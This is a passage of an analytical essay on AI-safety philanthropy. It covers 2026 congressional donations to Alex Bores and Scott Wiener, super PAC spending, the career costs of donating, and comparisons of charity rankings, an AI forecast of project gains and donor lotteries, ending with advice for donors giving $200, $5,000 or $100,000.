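Totals for AI spending on the race vary. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $21.3 million from the two networks. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Rogelberg's total is higher apparently because it includes other groups that supported Bores. By that count, AI money favoured Bores by more than two to one, but Bloomberg's $10 million almost closed the gap.

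AI company staff gave $272,000, which was small compared with these sums. By Neyman's cost estimates, that would have raised Bores's chance of winning by one to three percentage points, depending on when the money arrived. Other people worried about AI also gave, so the full effect was probably larger, but nobody has published a total for their donations.

Lasher won on 23 June 2026. With 87% of ballots counted, he had 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to The Forward's *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*. The Information reported a final gap of about 5,000 votes. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you", and he promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

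That promise reveals a flaw in Neyman's original estimate, which compared Bores with a loosely defined average member of Congress rather than with Lasher, the realistic alternative. If Lasher does half as much for AI safety as Bores would have done, gifts to Bores were worth half as much as Neyman calculated. The contest may also have pushed Lasher towards his promise, in which case Bores's donors got part of what they wanted even though he lost.

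### Whether the loss discredits the advice

Neyman had told donors that Bores would probably lose, so the loss is weak evidence against Neyman's estimate. Suppose a donor thought Bores's chance of winning was equally likely to be 30%, as Neyman estimated, or only 10%. The chance of a loss was 70% in the first case and 90% in the second, so after seeing one, the donor should lower their confidence in Neyman's estimate from 50% to 44%.

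The margin is more informative, and it mostly favours Neyman. In October he expected Lasher to get about 35% of the vote and Bores 25%, but Bores did ten points better. In the simple model, a gap of four points or less had only about a 13% chance, so the race was closer than most donors could have expected on launch day.

At the April rate of about five votes per $3,500 gift, closing the 5,000-vote gap would still have taken about $3.5 million in direct gifts, or 1,000 more donors. On launch day the same gift was worth about 26 votes, so fewer than 200 extra donors might have been enough. Both estimates are too low, because each additional dollar wins fewer votes. Still, they suggest that Neyman was right to press people to give early.

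The result provides almost no evidence about the other two parts of the estimate. The number of votes the gifts won is unknown, and nobody will find out how Bores would have behaved in Congress.

Before the vote, Smith predicted that people would judge the advice by the outcome anyway. He expected that if Bores lost by 2,000 votes or more, many of the people Smith had persuaded would feel short-changed and stop listening to him about elections. He pointed out that their efforts would not have changed the result if Bores had won comfortably, either.

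After Bores lost, his sympathisers disagreed about why. In one online discussion, a participant called the result disappointing but saw the race as a choice between two good candidates rather than a vote on AI, and urged people worried about AI to distance themselves from the left. Another, who had talked to voters in the district, replied that Bores had done best in the more progressive precincts and had needed more young people to turn out. They argued mostly about ideology and hardly discussed whether the donations had been good value.

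### Scott Wiener and the November elections

Two days after Bores announced, Scott Wiener entered the race for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. As a state senator he had written SB 1047 and SB 53, the two California AI safety bills that Encode co-sponsored. Neyman rated a launch-day gift to him at 75% of one to Bores, mainly because Pelosi had not said whether she would retire. He saw a 60% chance that she would, and gave Wiener a 45% chance of winning if she did and 10% if she didn't:

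0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 31%

Pelosi announced her retirement two weeks later. In November 2026 Wiener beat Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

Wiener, one of Neyman's two main recommendations, won. Neyman's October odds implied about a 45% chance that at least one of the two would win. Gifts to Wiener did not necessarily achieve more than gifts to Bores, though. Neyman expected an extra dollar to help Wiener less, partly because Wiener had raised $1 million before announcing his candidacy. He was also less sure that Wiener would put AI first, since Wiener is best known for his work on housing.

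The super PACs' results are even harder to interpret. Stan reports that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the 2026 elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million of this in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. In the closest contests, most Republicans lost whether Leading the Future or Public First had backed them, probably more because it was a bad year for Republicans than because of anything either network did.

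Both networks avoided most of the races where money might have mattered. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They had put $50.7 million into primaries earlier in the year. Rogelberg notes that AI groups have usually backed incumbents, who nearly always win.

A group can have a high win rate and no influence. Suppose one group backs 20 incumbents who each have a 95% chance of winning anyway, while another backs ten underdogs and raises each one's chance from 20% to 30%. About 19 of the incumbents win, as many as would have won without the group's support. About three of the underdogs win, one more than without the second group's money. Even someone who knew each candidate's odds before the donations would need results from well over 100 similar races to distinguish a 30% chance of winning from a 20% chance.

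Win rates are better evidence of how politicians will see a group. Leading the Future could present Bores's defeat as a warning even if its advertisements had helped him. Neyman suspected they had, by attracting sympathetic press coverage. He had heard from people in Washington that advisers were already telling members of Congress to avoid the subject. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted after the primary that the loss would scare off future candidates. Wiener's victory and the defeat in South Carolina make the warning less convincing than it was in June.

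### Who may give, and who should hesitate

US citizens and permanent residents can give a federal candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A candidate who loses the primary has to return the general election money. In October, Neyman gave Bores an 80% chance of losing the primary, so the second $3,500 would cost a donor only $700 on average. It would still count towards the fundraising totals that impress potential endorsers. Giving the second $3,500 after 31 March, the last quarterly deadline before the primary, had almost no benefit.

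Refunds can be slow. One donor to an earlier losing campaign waited nine months, so anyone who gave Bores the full amount and has heard nothing about a refund should contact the campaign. ActBlue, the website most Democrats use to collect donations, keeps 4%, or $280 of a $7,000 gift. Giving by bank transfer avoids the fee.

Anyone can look up donations that total more than $200, and an employer might hold them against an applicant. Federal law protects most civil servants from political discrimination, but Neyman believed that the Trump administration was ignoring that law for some jobs. One donor commented on his post that nobody checks such records, and that J.D. Vance became vice president after calling Trump an idiot. Another objected that federal hiring is a special case. The objection seems right, since a government that wants loyal staff has a reason to search the records.

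Neyman tried to compare this cost with the benefit of a gift. Let *p* be the chance that a donor will seek a federal job, and *r* the good they would do in it, as a share of the good Bores would do in Congress. He guessed that a donation would cost a technical researcher the job 10% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.1 × *p* × *r*. He put the benefit of giving $7,000 to Bores on launch day, and to similar candidates later, at 0.2% of a Bores victory. Giving is then worthwhile if

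*p* × *r* < 2%

He halved the limit to 1% for people who work on AI policy because he expected more discrimination in policy jobs. A technical researcher with a 10% chance of seeking a federal job, who would do 3% as much good there as Bores in Congress, scores 0.3% and should give. A policy researcher who would do the same amount of good but has a 50% chance of seeking such a job scores 1.5%, which is over the 1% limit, and so shouldn't give. By April the benefit of giving had fallen, and the limit for technical researchers was about 0.4%, so the decision was close for many of them.

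For people who might want a government job or a reputation for neutrality, small gifts are the worst option, because they leave a public record and do little good. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025) advises people who would give less than $500 a year to politics not to bother, and advises anyone who wants to be a nonpartisan public intellectual to give nothing. Zach Stein-Perlman, who shared the post, suggested that people planning to give Democrats less than $1,000 consider giving either nothing or more than that. This advice doesn't apply to people without such career concerns, such as a nurse or a shopkeeper with $100 to spare.

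### Party politics, retaliation and hidden donors

Bores and Wiener are both Democrats, and some donors worry that supporting them will turn AI safety into a Democratic cause. One reply is that Manhattan and San Francisco elect Democrats anyway, so the gifts affected only which Democrat won. Donors can also support Republicans through Public First's Republican arm or ask the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, to suggest some. But the way volunteers campaigned suggests the worry is justified. A canvasser quoted by Smith turned AI regulation into a fight with Trump, winning over several voters in about 30 seconds each by telling them that one of Trump's biggest donors was paying for the attacks on Bores.

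Neyman had allowed for retaliation, but he expected Leading the Future to spend about $2 million if it entered the race, and it spent about $8 million. His discount for this risk assumed that an extra $1 million in gifts would raise the chance of such an attack by 5 percentage points, and that a dollar of super PAC spending has a quarter of the effect of a dollar given early. With an $8 million attack, the same assumptions make gifts about 16% less effective instead of 10%, which would not have changed his advice. The discount would be much larger if the gifts had made Bores a target, but Neyman had estimated an 80% chance that the network would get involved even if Bores raised very little.

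Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, makes a broader version of the argument. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future might not exist if Anthropic hadn't pushed for state AI laws. He may be right, but this is an argument against trying to pass AI laws at all, and it would apply equally to lobbying and letter-writing.

The safety side has also hidden some of its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that at least $5.5 million had reached Public First's super PACs through Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic had barred the group from using its gift in federal elections, so this money came from other donors. By mid-2026, Public First Action had sent nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Leading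 the Future names the donors to its super PACs, but it also funds an advocacy group that keeps its other donors private.

Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave Public First $500,000 under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard, but it looks bad for a network that campaigns for AI companies to be more open. It also helped Leading the Future, whose co-leader Josh Vlasto complained to Fortune (2026) that Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" were trying to send Bores to Congress. Donors who dislike secrecy can give to the candidate instead. The candidate also decides how to spend that money, whereas a super PAC has to guess what would help.

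### The claim that political gifts do five times as much good

In an October 2025 comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* (Eevee, 2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that some gifts to politicians and political committees seemed five times as effective as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. He didn't show a calculation, but offered details to people who could give at least $20,000. A reader can't check the number or find out which gifts it covers, though Stein-Perlman knew the field well and some political plans have to stay private to work.

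Neyman made an even stronger claim that December, rating gifts to Bores as about 25 times as good as gifts to a charity like the Long-Term Future Fund, or about ten times as good for donors who care only about preventing AI from taking over. The first figure is higher because Neyman also values having honest and competent people in government if AI stays under control.

All three multiples depend on timing. Neyman's cost per point rose 2.8 times, from $105,000 for gifts later in 2025 to about $290,000 by April. If nothing else changed, his multiple of 25 would have fallen to about nine, and his multiple of ten to between three and four. Stein-Perlman's multiple of five, if it applied to Bores at all, would have fallen to about 1.8. If Lasher will do half as much good in the seat as Bores would have, that 1.8 drops to 0.9, which makes a late gift to Bores slightly worse than one to a good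 lobbying group.

These adjustments use Neyman's own model, so they are no more certain than the model. But they suggest that the large multiples applied only to the first few weeks of an unusual campaign. A donor who hears a similar figure about a candidate in 2028 should ask when it was calculated, how much money has entered the race since, and what the likely winner thinks about AI.

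## How donors rank organisations

A donor who has chosen a kind of work to fund must still choose among dozens of organisations. Some people have published their choices for others to copy. Among four examples, one is based on an evaluator's judgement, another on a policy goal, a third on a formula that pools many donors' choices, and the fourth on an AI forecaster.

### One evaluator's list

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) sorted more than 80 entries by how confident he was that each was at least a good choice. He had come across many of them as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also graded how much money each could use as "low" (under about $250,000), "medium" (up to $2 million) or "high" (more than $2 million).

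The confidence grades narrow the field less than a donor might hope. Nearly half of the entries have a high confidence grade, and even a low grade is favourable, because Mowshowitz left out groups he considered poor choices without comment. He also left out groups that asked him to, groups he didn't know well enough, and groups his frank opinion might have hurt. ControlAI and PauseAI have no entry, and readers can't tell which of these reasons applies.

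A commenter found a worse problem with the funding grades. The grades measure how much money a group could absorb, so a tiny group that will close next month without $50,000 gets a "low", and someone skimming the list for groups in need would skip it. Yet a donor with $1,000 may well do the most good by giving to a group that can't absorb much.

Mowshowitz's advice on how to give will stay useful for longer than his grades of organisations. He thinks people give best where they have local knowledge, such as when they know of a former colleague's unfunded project. If the project lacks funding only because larger funders have never heard of it, a donor can do a lot of good for the money.

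Mowshowitz also warns donors against asking only what their next dollar will do. Suppose a group has $300,000, enough for its best project, and wants another $100,000 for a weaker one. If donors pay only for work that is at risk, the group can raise more by funding the weaker project first and announcing that the best one is in danger. To avoid this, he wants donors to help pay for core work and to reward people for what they have already achieved. This is a good argument against using marginal value as the only test, especially for large donors, whose habits other people notice. It matters less for someone giving $1,000, which has little effect on how a charity plans its budget.

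Mowshowitz put his own policy group first on the list and himself second, and he has longstanding ties to his top pick overall, Lightcone Infrastructure. He disclosed all of this. The list's age is now a bigger drawback, since he had no time to update it in 2026. In 2025 he wrote that the AI Futures Project needed no money, but by the following July it was asking for $456,000.

### Starting from a policy goal

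Michael Dickens decides what he wants to happen, then looks for groups that could bring it about. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%.

*Where I Am Donating in 2024* uses a rough model to compare policy work with alignment research. It treats a gift to research like a vote, which matters only if it tips the result. The median guess is that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. The model treats both figures as very uncertain, so the ranges of possible cost and spending overlap, and research keeps some value. If both figures were fairly certain, an extra dollar would have almost no chance of tipping the result.

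In Dickens's model, policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised this to over 1,000 times, while research was more cost-effective if the chance of solving alignment without government help was near 50%. The result depends almost entirely on how hard the donor thinks alignment is. Dickens acknowledges that he chose policy before he built the model.

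He would have preferred to let an expert choose the groups. But most grantmakers focused on technical research, and he distrusted Open Philanthropy's judgement on policy so much that he generally avoided anything it had funded. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended seven policy groups, but these included the three he liked least of all he reviewed. So he listed every AI policy group he could find and spent one to two hours on each, stopping as soon as he found a reason not to give. This is an efficient way to pick one recipient, but it risks rejecting a good group because of a bad first impression.

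By 2025 he trusted people in the field even less, and thought a large minority of them were predictably making things worse. He gave MIRI extra credit because he had liked it for ten years and expected to go on liking it. That seems like a weak reason, because MIRI had switched from mathematics to campaigning in that time.

Dickens still sometimes relies on others. When Palisade Research, which shows policymakers what AI systems can do in an attack, didn't answer his emails about its finances, he took the Survival and Flourishing Fund's word that Palisade could use more money. Other donors rely in turn on his reviews, at least one of which took only two hours. One reader had given almost $30,000 in a year, 70% of it to AI policy groups and most of that to Palisade, and credited Dickens's posts with inspiring much of this giving.

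### Pooling many donors' choices

GiveWiki tried to rank projects without requiring outsiders to trust any one person. Its ranking for the 2023 giving season used data from 220 donors and covered 88 projects, nearly all of them at least partly about AI safety. According to *Regrant up to $600,000 with GiveWiki*, people registered their past donations, and evaluators later judged the results of the projects they had funded. Donors who had backed successful projects scored higher, and their other choices then counted for more in the ranking.

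FAR.AI came first, followed by the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works on international cooperation, and the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research. The order of the top 22 projects means little, because they all scored between 186 and 213, but the 23rd scored far lower.

The cause was a rule against relying on one person. If a single donor supplied over 90% of a project's support, GiveWiki ignored that donor until others joined in. Among 92 ranked donors, the best counted for 92 points, the next for 91, and so on down to one. If nothing else had affected the score, a project backed by the top donor and the 90th would have got 97% of its support from the top donor, whom GiveWiki would then have ignored. If the 80th donor had backed it instead of the 90th, the top donor's share would have been 88% and would have counted. A project could therefore lose its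 main donor's support in the ranking because one minor donor hadn't filled in a form.

The three donors with the most influence on the ranking were Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, whose grants GiveWiki had copied from public records. Only 36 donors had supplied their own histories. The ranking therefore mostly reflected the views of a few large funders. It also did not reflect how much money each group still needed, so it was a poor guide for small donors on both counts.

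The ranking also appears dormant. Dawn Drescher, who worked on it, now describes building an AI tool for mental health. The *Donation guide* still suggests GiveWiki as a place to find projects. Scoring donors by their results is still a good idea, but it would need many more donors and regular evaluations to work.

### An AI forecast of what a gift changes

In August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasting software, estimated how much difference donations would make to 18 projects. The employee who published the results disclosed the connection. The results are free but advertise the company's product, so the company has a reason to make its method look useful.

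FutureSearch wanted to separate the effect of a donation from the donor's skill at choosing projects, so it asked how likely each project was to succeed if a particular donor gave nothing, part of what the project wanted, or all of it. The forecast for no donation allowed for other donors stepping in. Suppose the projects a careful donor funds succeed 60% of the time, and those the donor rejects succeed 30% of the time. If the funded projects would have succeeded 50% of the time without the gift, the gift accounts for only 10 of the 30 percentage points between the two groups.

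A project counted as a success if, by the end of 2028, an outside person or organisation had publicly staked something on its new work. FutureSearch chose a specific version of this test for each project and left out projects that the test didn't suit, such as a debate show about AI risk. The software ran 78 searches and read 39 pages per project on average, and didn't contact the applicants. The table shows half of the results, and its last column divides the gain by the amount requested.

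| Project | Success by the end of 2028 | Sum asked | Chance with no gift | Chance with the full sum | Gain in points | Points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 lawmakers from G7 countries other than the US back its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Evitable | Two national politicians or civil society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49 million | 57% | 83% | 26 | 1.7 |
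| Palisade Research | Two congressional hearings or US government publications cite new findings | $1.13 million | 40% | 59% | 19 | 1.7 |
| Abram Demski's theoretical research | Two AI safety groups or researchers adopt it | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups or researchers adopt two of its projects | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or safety institutes use its tools in official tests | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
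| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 8 | 1.8 |
| Timaeus | Two outside groups or researchers use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |

FutureSearch sorted the projects by gain, which favours those that asked for the most money. Ranking them by gain per dollar requested moves AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects, from joint 12th to first of the 18. ControlAI falls from first to sixth, and Evitable from second to 13th. The camp can't use much more than $50,000, so its first place is useful to a few small donors but not to someone with $1 million to give.

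Returns also fall quickly, which the average does not show. ControlAI's first $250,000 adds 15 points, or 6 per $100,000, while the other $750,000 adds 16 points, or about 2 per $100,000. The smallest gains may be noise. If either Timaeus forecast is off by two points, the true gain for Timaeus could be anywhere from one to five points.

The gain also depends heavily on the threshold FutureSearch chose. Suppose a campaign expects four signatures without a gift and six with it, and lawmakers sign independently of each other. The gift raises the chance of getting at least five signatures from 37% to 71%, a gain of 34 points, but it raises the chance of getting at least ten only from 1% to 8%, a gain of about eight points. PauseAI US may therefore rank low partly because ten members of Congress was a high threshold for it.

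Even an accurate forecast wouldn't measure how much a gift reduces the danger. A lawmaker can sign a statement and do nothing else, and an official report can cite a finding without using it. A private conversation that changes a minister's mind may leave no public record. FutureSearch accepts that uptake is only a proxy for impact. To use the table, a donor has to decide how much each success is worth. By the averages above, ControlAI's 250 lawmakers would have to reduce the danger about six times as much as two adopted camp projects for a dollar to do equal good at both. A donor who expects a treaty to come from parliaments might easily believe that they would.

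One commenter on a draft by Chen called AI systems "superhuman at forecasting". If so, their single forecasts would be more credible than most people's guesses, but the gains they predict from extra funding are harder to check. By 2029 anyone will be able to see whether ControlAI reached 250 lawmakers, but not what would have happened with $1 million less, because each project ends up with only one level of funding. Testing the predicted gains properly would take many projects and donors willing to choose among them at random.

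### Where the rankings disagree

Few groups appear in more than two of the rankings. In the table below, a dash means that a group has no entry, that it was outside GiveWiki's top three, or that Dickens didn't discuss it in 2025.

| Group | Mowshowitz's confidence | Dickens | GiveWiki | FutureSearch's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | High | Among his favourites | – | 19 |
| MIRI | High | Among his favourites | – | – |
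| ControlAI | – | Favourite 501(c)(4), tentatively | – | 31 |
| PauseAI US | – | First choice | – | 8 |
| Timaeus | High | – | – | 3 |
| Alignment Research Center | High | – | 3rd | – |
| FAR.AI | Medium | – | 1st | – |
| Simon Institute | Low | – | 2nd | – |
| Apart Research | Low | – | – | 22 |

Palisade does best overall, but its supporters aren't fully independent, so it would be fairer to count two and a half endorsements than three. Mowshowitz helped choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, and Dickens cited that fund's support for Palisade. Dickens also disclosed that he has friends at Palisade.

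Mowshowitz and FutureSearch rated Timaeus differently mostly because they asked different questions. Mowshowitz asked whether it did good work and relied on praise from respected researchers, while FutureSearch asked what one donor's money would change. An excellent group with other funders should score well on the first question and badly on the second. Small gifts to Timaeus matter even less now that Coefficient Giving has made it a very large grant. The same difference explains some of GiveWiki's results, since GiveWiki rewarded the Simon Institute for its past backers. Mowshowitz gave the institute low confidence because he found it hard to tell useful diplomacy from talk.

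Dickens and Mowshowitz hold different beliefs about AI, which is why Dickens leaves out research groups that Mowshowitz recommends. Dickens doubts that researchers will solve alignment in time. Mowshowitz also worries about extinction, but values long-shot mathematical work and thinks the world should let people try it. A donor could agree with both about the quality of every group and still follow only one writer's recommendations.

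The case for donating to PauseAI US also depends on how soon a donor expects dangerous AI. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that little time is left to slow AI down and that grassroots campaigning may be the most underfunded area of AI safety. A donor who expects dangerous AI in 20 years has less reason to fund grassroots groups quickly. Gates once founded a grassroots group, and the groups in the post mostly wrote their own descriptions, so the post is better evidence of what they want than of what they achieve.

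Some disagreements depend on evidence that a donor could collect. Dickens read reports by the Center for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and was 75% confident that they weren't good. One, for example, recommended that companies use outside auditors but gave those auditors no real power. Mowshowitz asked someone with experience of the British government, who thought highly of the group. Both assessments could be right, since a think tank can publish bland reports and give useful advice in private. A large donor could ask more officials about the group.

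Rankings also depend on values, such as how much animals should count, which better evidence about the groups wouldn't settle. Dickens worries that an AI that serves people might still be terrible for animals. Using an illustrative 20% chance of a bad outcome for animals, he points out that work on the problem gets far less than 20% as much money as AI safety. He still gives to groups that want a pause, partly because a pause would also allow more time for work on animals.

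### Donor lotteries

All four rankings are meant to save donors time. A donor lottery does so by making most of the donors' research unnecessary. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* notes that long research is hard to justify for a modest gift, and that choosing a fund to trust is also difficult.

Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a lottery, and the winner decides where to donate the whole $100,000. Each person has a 1% chance of winning, so on average they direct $1,000, the same amount they put in. If all 100 people instead chose separately and spent 10 hours each, they would use 1,000 hours. In the lottery, only the winner has to choose, and they can spend 50 hours on it. Total research time then falls by 95%, while each dollar gets a more careful decision.

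Let *g*(*h*) be the good that a dollar does after *h* hours of research. Giving alone produces 1,000 × *g*(10). The lottery produces, on average for each person,

1/100 × 100,000 × *g*(50) = 1,000 × *g*(50)

The lottery therefore does more good whenever 50 hours of research lead to a better choice than 10. A reply to *Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* points out that even a winner who does no extra research loses nothing on average, because the other entrants have saved their time. The calculation assumes that $100,000 can do as much good per dollar as $1,000. This assumption fails if the winner's best idea is a project that needs only $5,000, though the winner can split the money. A large pot can also fund things that $1,000 can't, such as a researcher's salary for a year.

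An entrant doesn't have to trust the other entrants' judgement. The others decide where the pot goes if they win, but they would have given their own money to the same choices anyway. If the lottery doesn't sell out and only 60 people enter, a wealthy backer can cover the missing $40,000 in return for a 40% chance of winning. *The 2023 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (2023) offered a $100,000 pot and appealed for more such backers so that later pots could be larger.

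Donor lotteries suit some donors badly. *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* asks people with an unusual idea that nobody else will fund to stay out and pay for it themselves. If they enter, there is a 99% chance that the idea will go unfunded. The pot also belongs to a charity, so the winner can't give it to a political candidate. And some people want to feel that they chose where their own money went.

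Past winners have often published their reasoning. *Donor lotteries* lists several reports, including one on the 2017 lottery by Adam Gleave, who now runs FAR.AI. *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) reports that Giving What We Can had run 16 lotteries since 2018, worth $4.7 million in total. It held its last in January 2025 and was looking for another organisation to take over, so donors need to check whether one has. Ten friends who each plan to give $1,000 can get much the same benefit without a host. They draw lots to choose one person to do the research, then each gives directly to whatever that person recommends.

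### Choosing with $200, $5,000 or $100,000

A donor can estimate how much time to spend researching a gift. For example, careful research might make the gift do 20% more good, and the donor might be willing to give up an hour of free time for the equivalent of an extra $40 in donations.

| Gift | Value of choosing 20% better | Break-even time | Reasonable time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $40 | 1 hour | Up to half an hour |
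| $5,000 | $1,000 | 25 hours | 10 to 15 hours |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | 500 hours | 100 to 200 hours, some of it paid |

At the break-even point, the time spent on research is worth as much as the research gains, so it makes sense to stop well before then. Donors also tend to learn the most in the first few hours.

**The donor with $200** should begin with people they know. If a friend's project needs a laptop or a train fare, $200 may solve the problem today. Otherwise, the donor's main decision is whether to support research, ordinary safety rules or a halt to AI development, and no ranking can make that decision for them. Someone who wants research can give to a specialist fund. Mowshowitz considers funds a sensible choice for small gifts, although he wouldn't use them for the money he directs himself. Someone who wants a halt could choose PauseAI US. Either way, they should then stop researching,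 because any improvement to a $200 gift wouldn't justify another evening of reading.

**The donor with $5,000** has time to compare a few groups. A good start is to find an evaluator who wants the same things, take three names from that person's list, and send each group the same short email:

- What would you do with another $5,000 that you can't do now?
- When will your money run out?
- Which funders have turned you down, and what reasons did they give?

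A vague reply to the first question is a reason to choose another group. The donor should then ask someone in the field who doesn't work for any of the three what worries them about each. A donation can also make more difference to a smaller group. By FutureSearch's estimates, $5,000 would cover a tenth of what AI Safety Camp wanted and add about one percentage point to its chance of success, while the same money at Transluce would add about a fortieth of a point. If no group stands out after 15 hours, a donor lottery is a good alternative. In a $100,000 pot, $5,000 buys a 5% chance of winning, so a donor who plans to spend 50 hours on research if they win would spend two and a half hours on average.

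**The donor with $100,000** can change what a small group does for a year, and needs to ask harder questions:

- Would a large funder pay for this if I didn't? The quickest way to find out is to ask the funder.
- Can the group manage when my money ends, or will it hire people it has to dismiss a year later?
- Do I want to pick projects, or pick an evaluator and follow that person's advice?
- What would make me give again, and what would make me stop?

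This donor can join Lightcone Commons or talk to ControlAI, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks outside funders for at least $250,000. Spending $3,000 on a few days of an expert's time is reasonable if the advice could change where the rest of the money goes. The donor should also read a group's critics and speak to its former staff, which hardly anyone giving $5,000 does.

Generous donors attract people who want their money. Mowshowitz reports that Tallinn set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely so that others would make the funding decisions and he could talk to people without wondering whether they were fundraising. Someone with $100,000 can reduce the same problem by giving anonymously, or by telling everyone who asks that an evaluator decides. They can also pay half of a grant now and half in six months, after checking whether the group has done what it planned.
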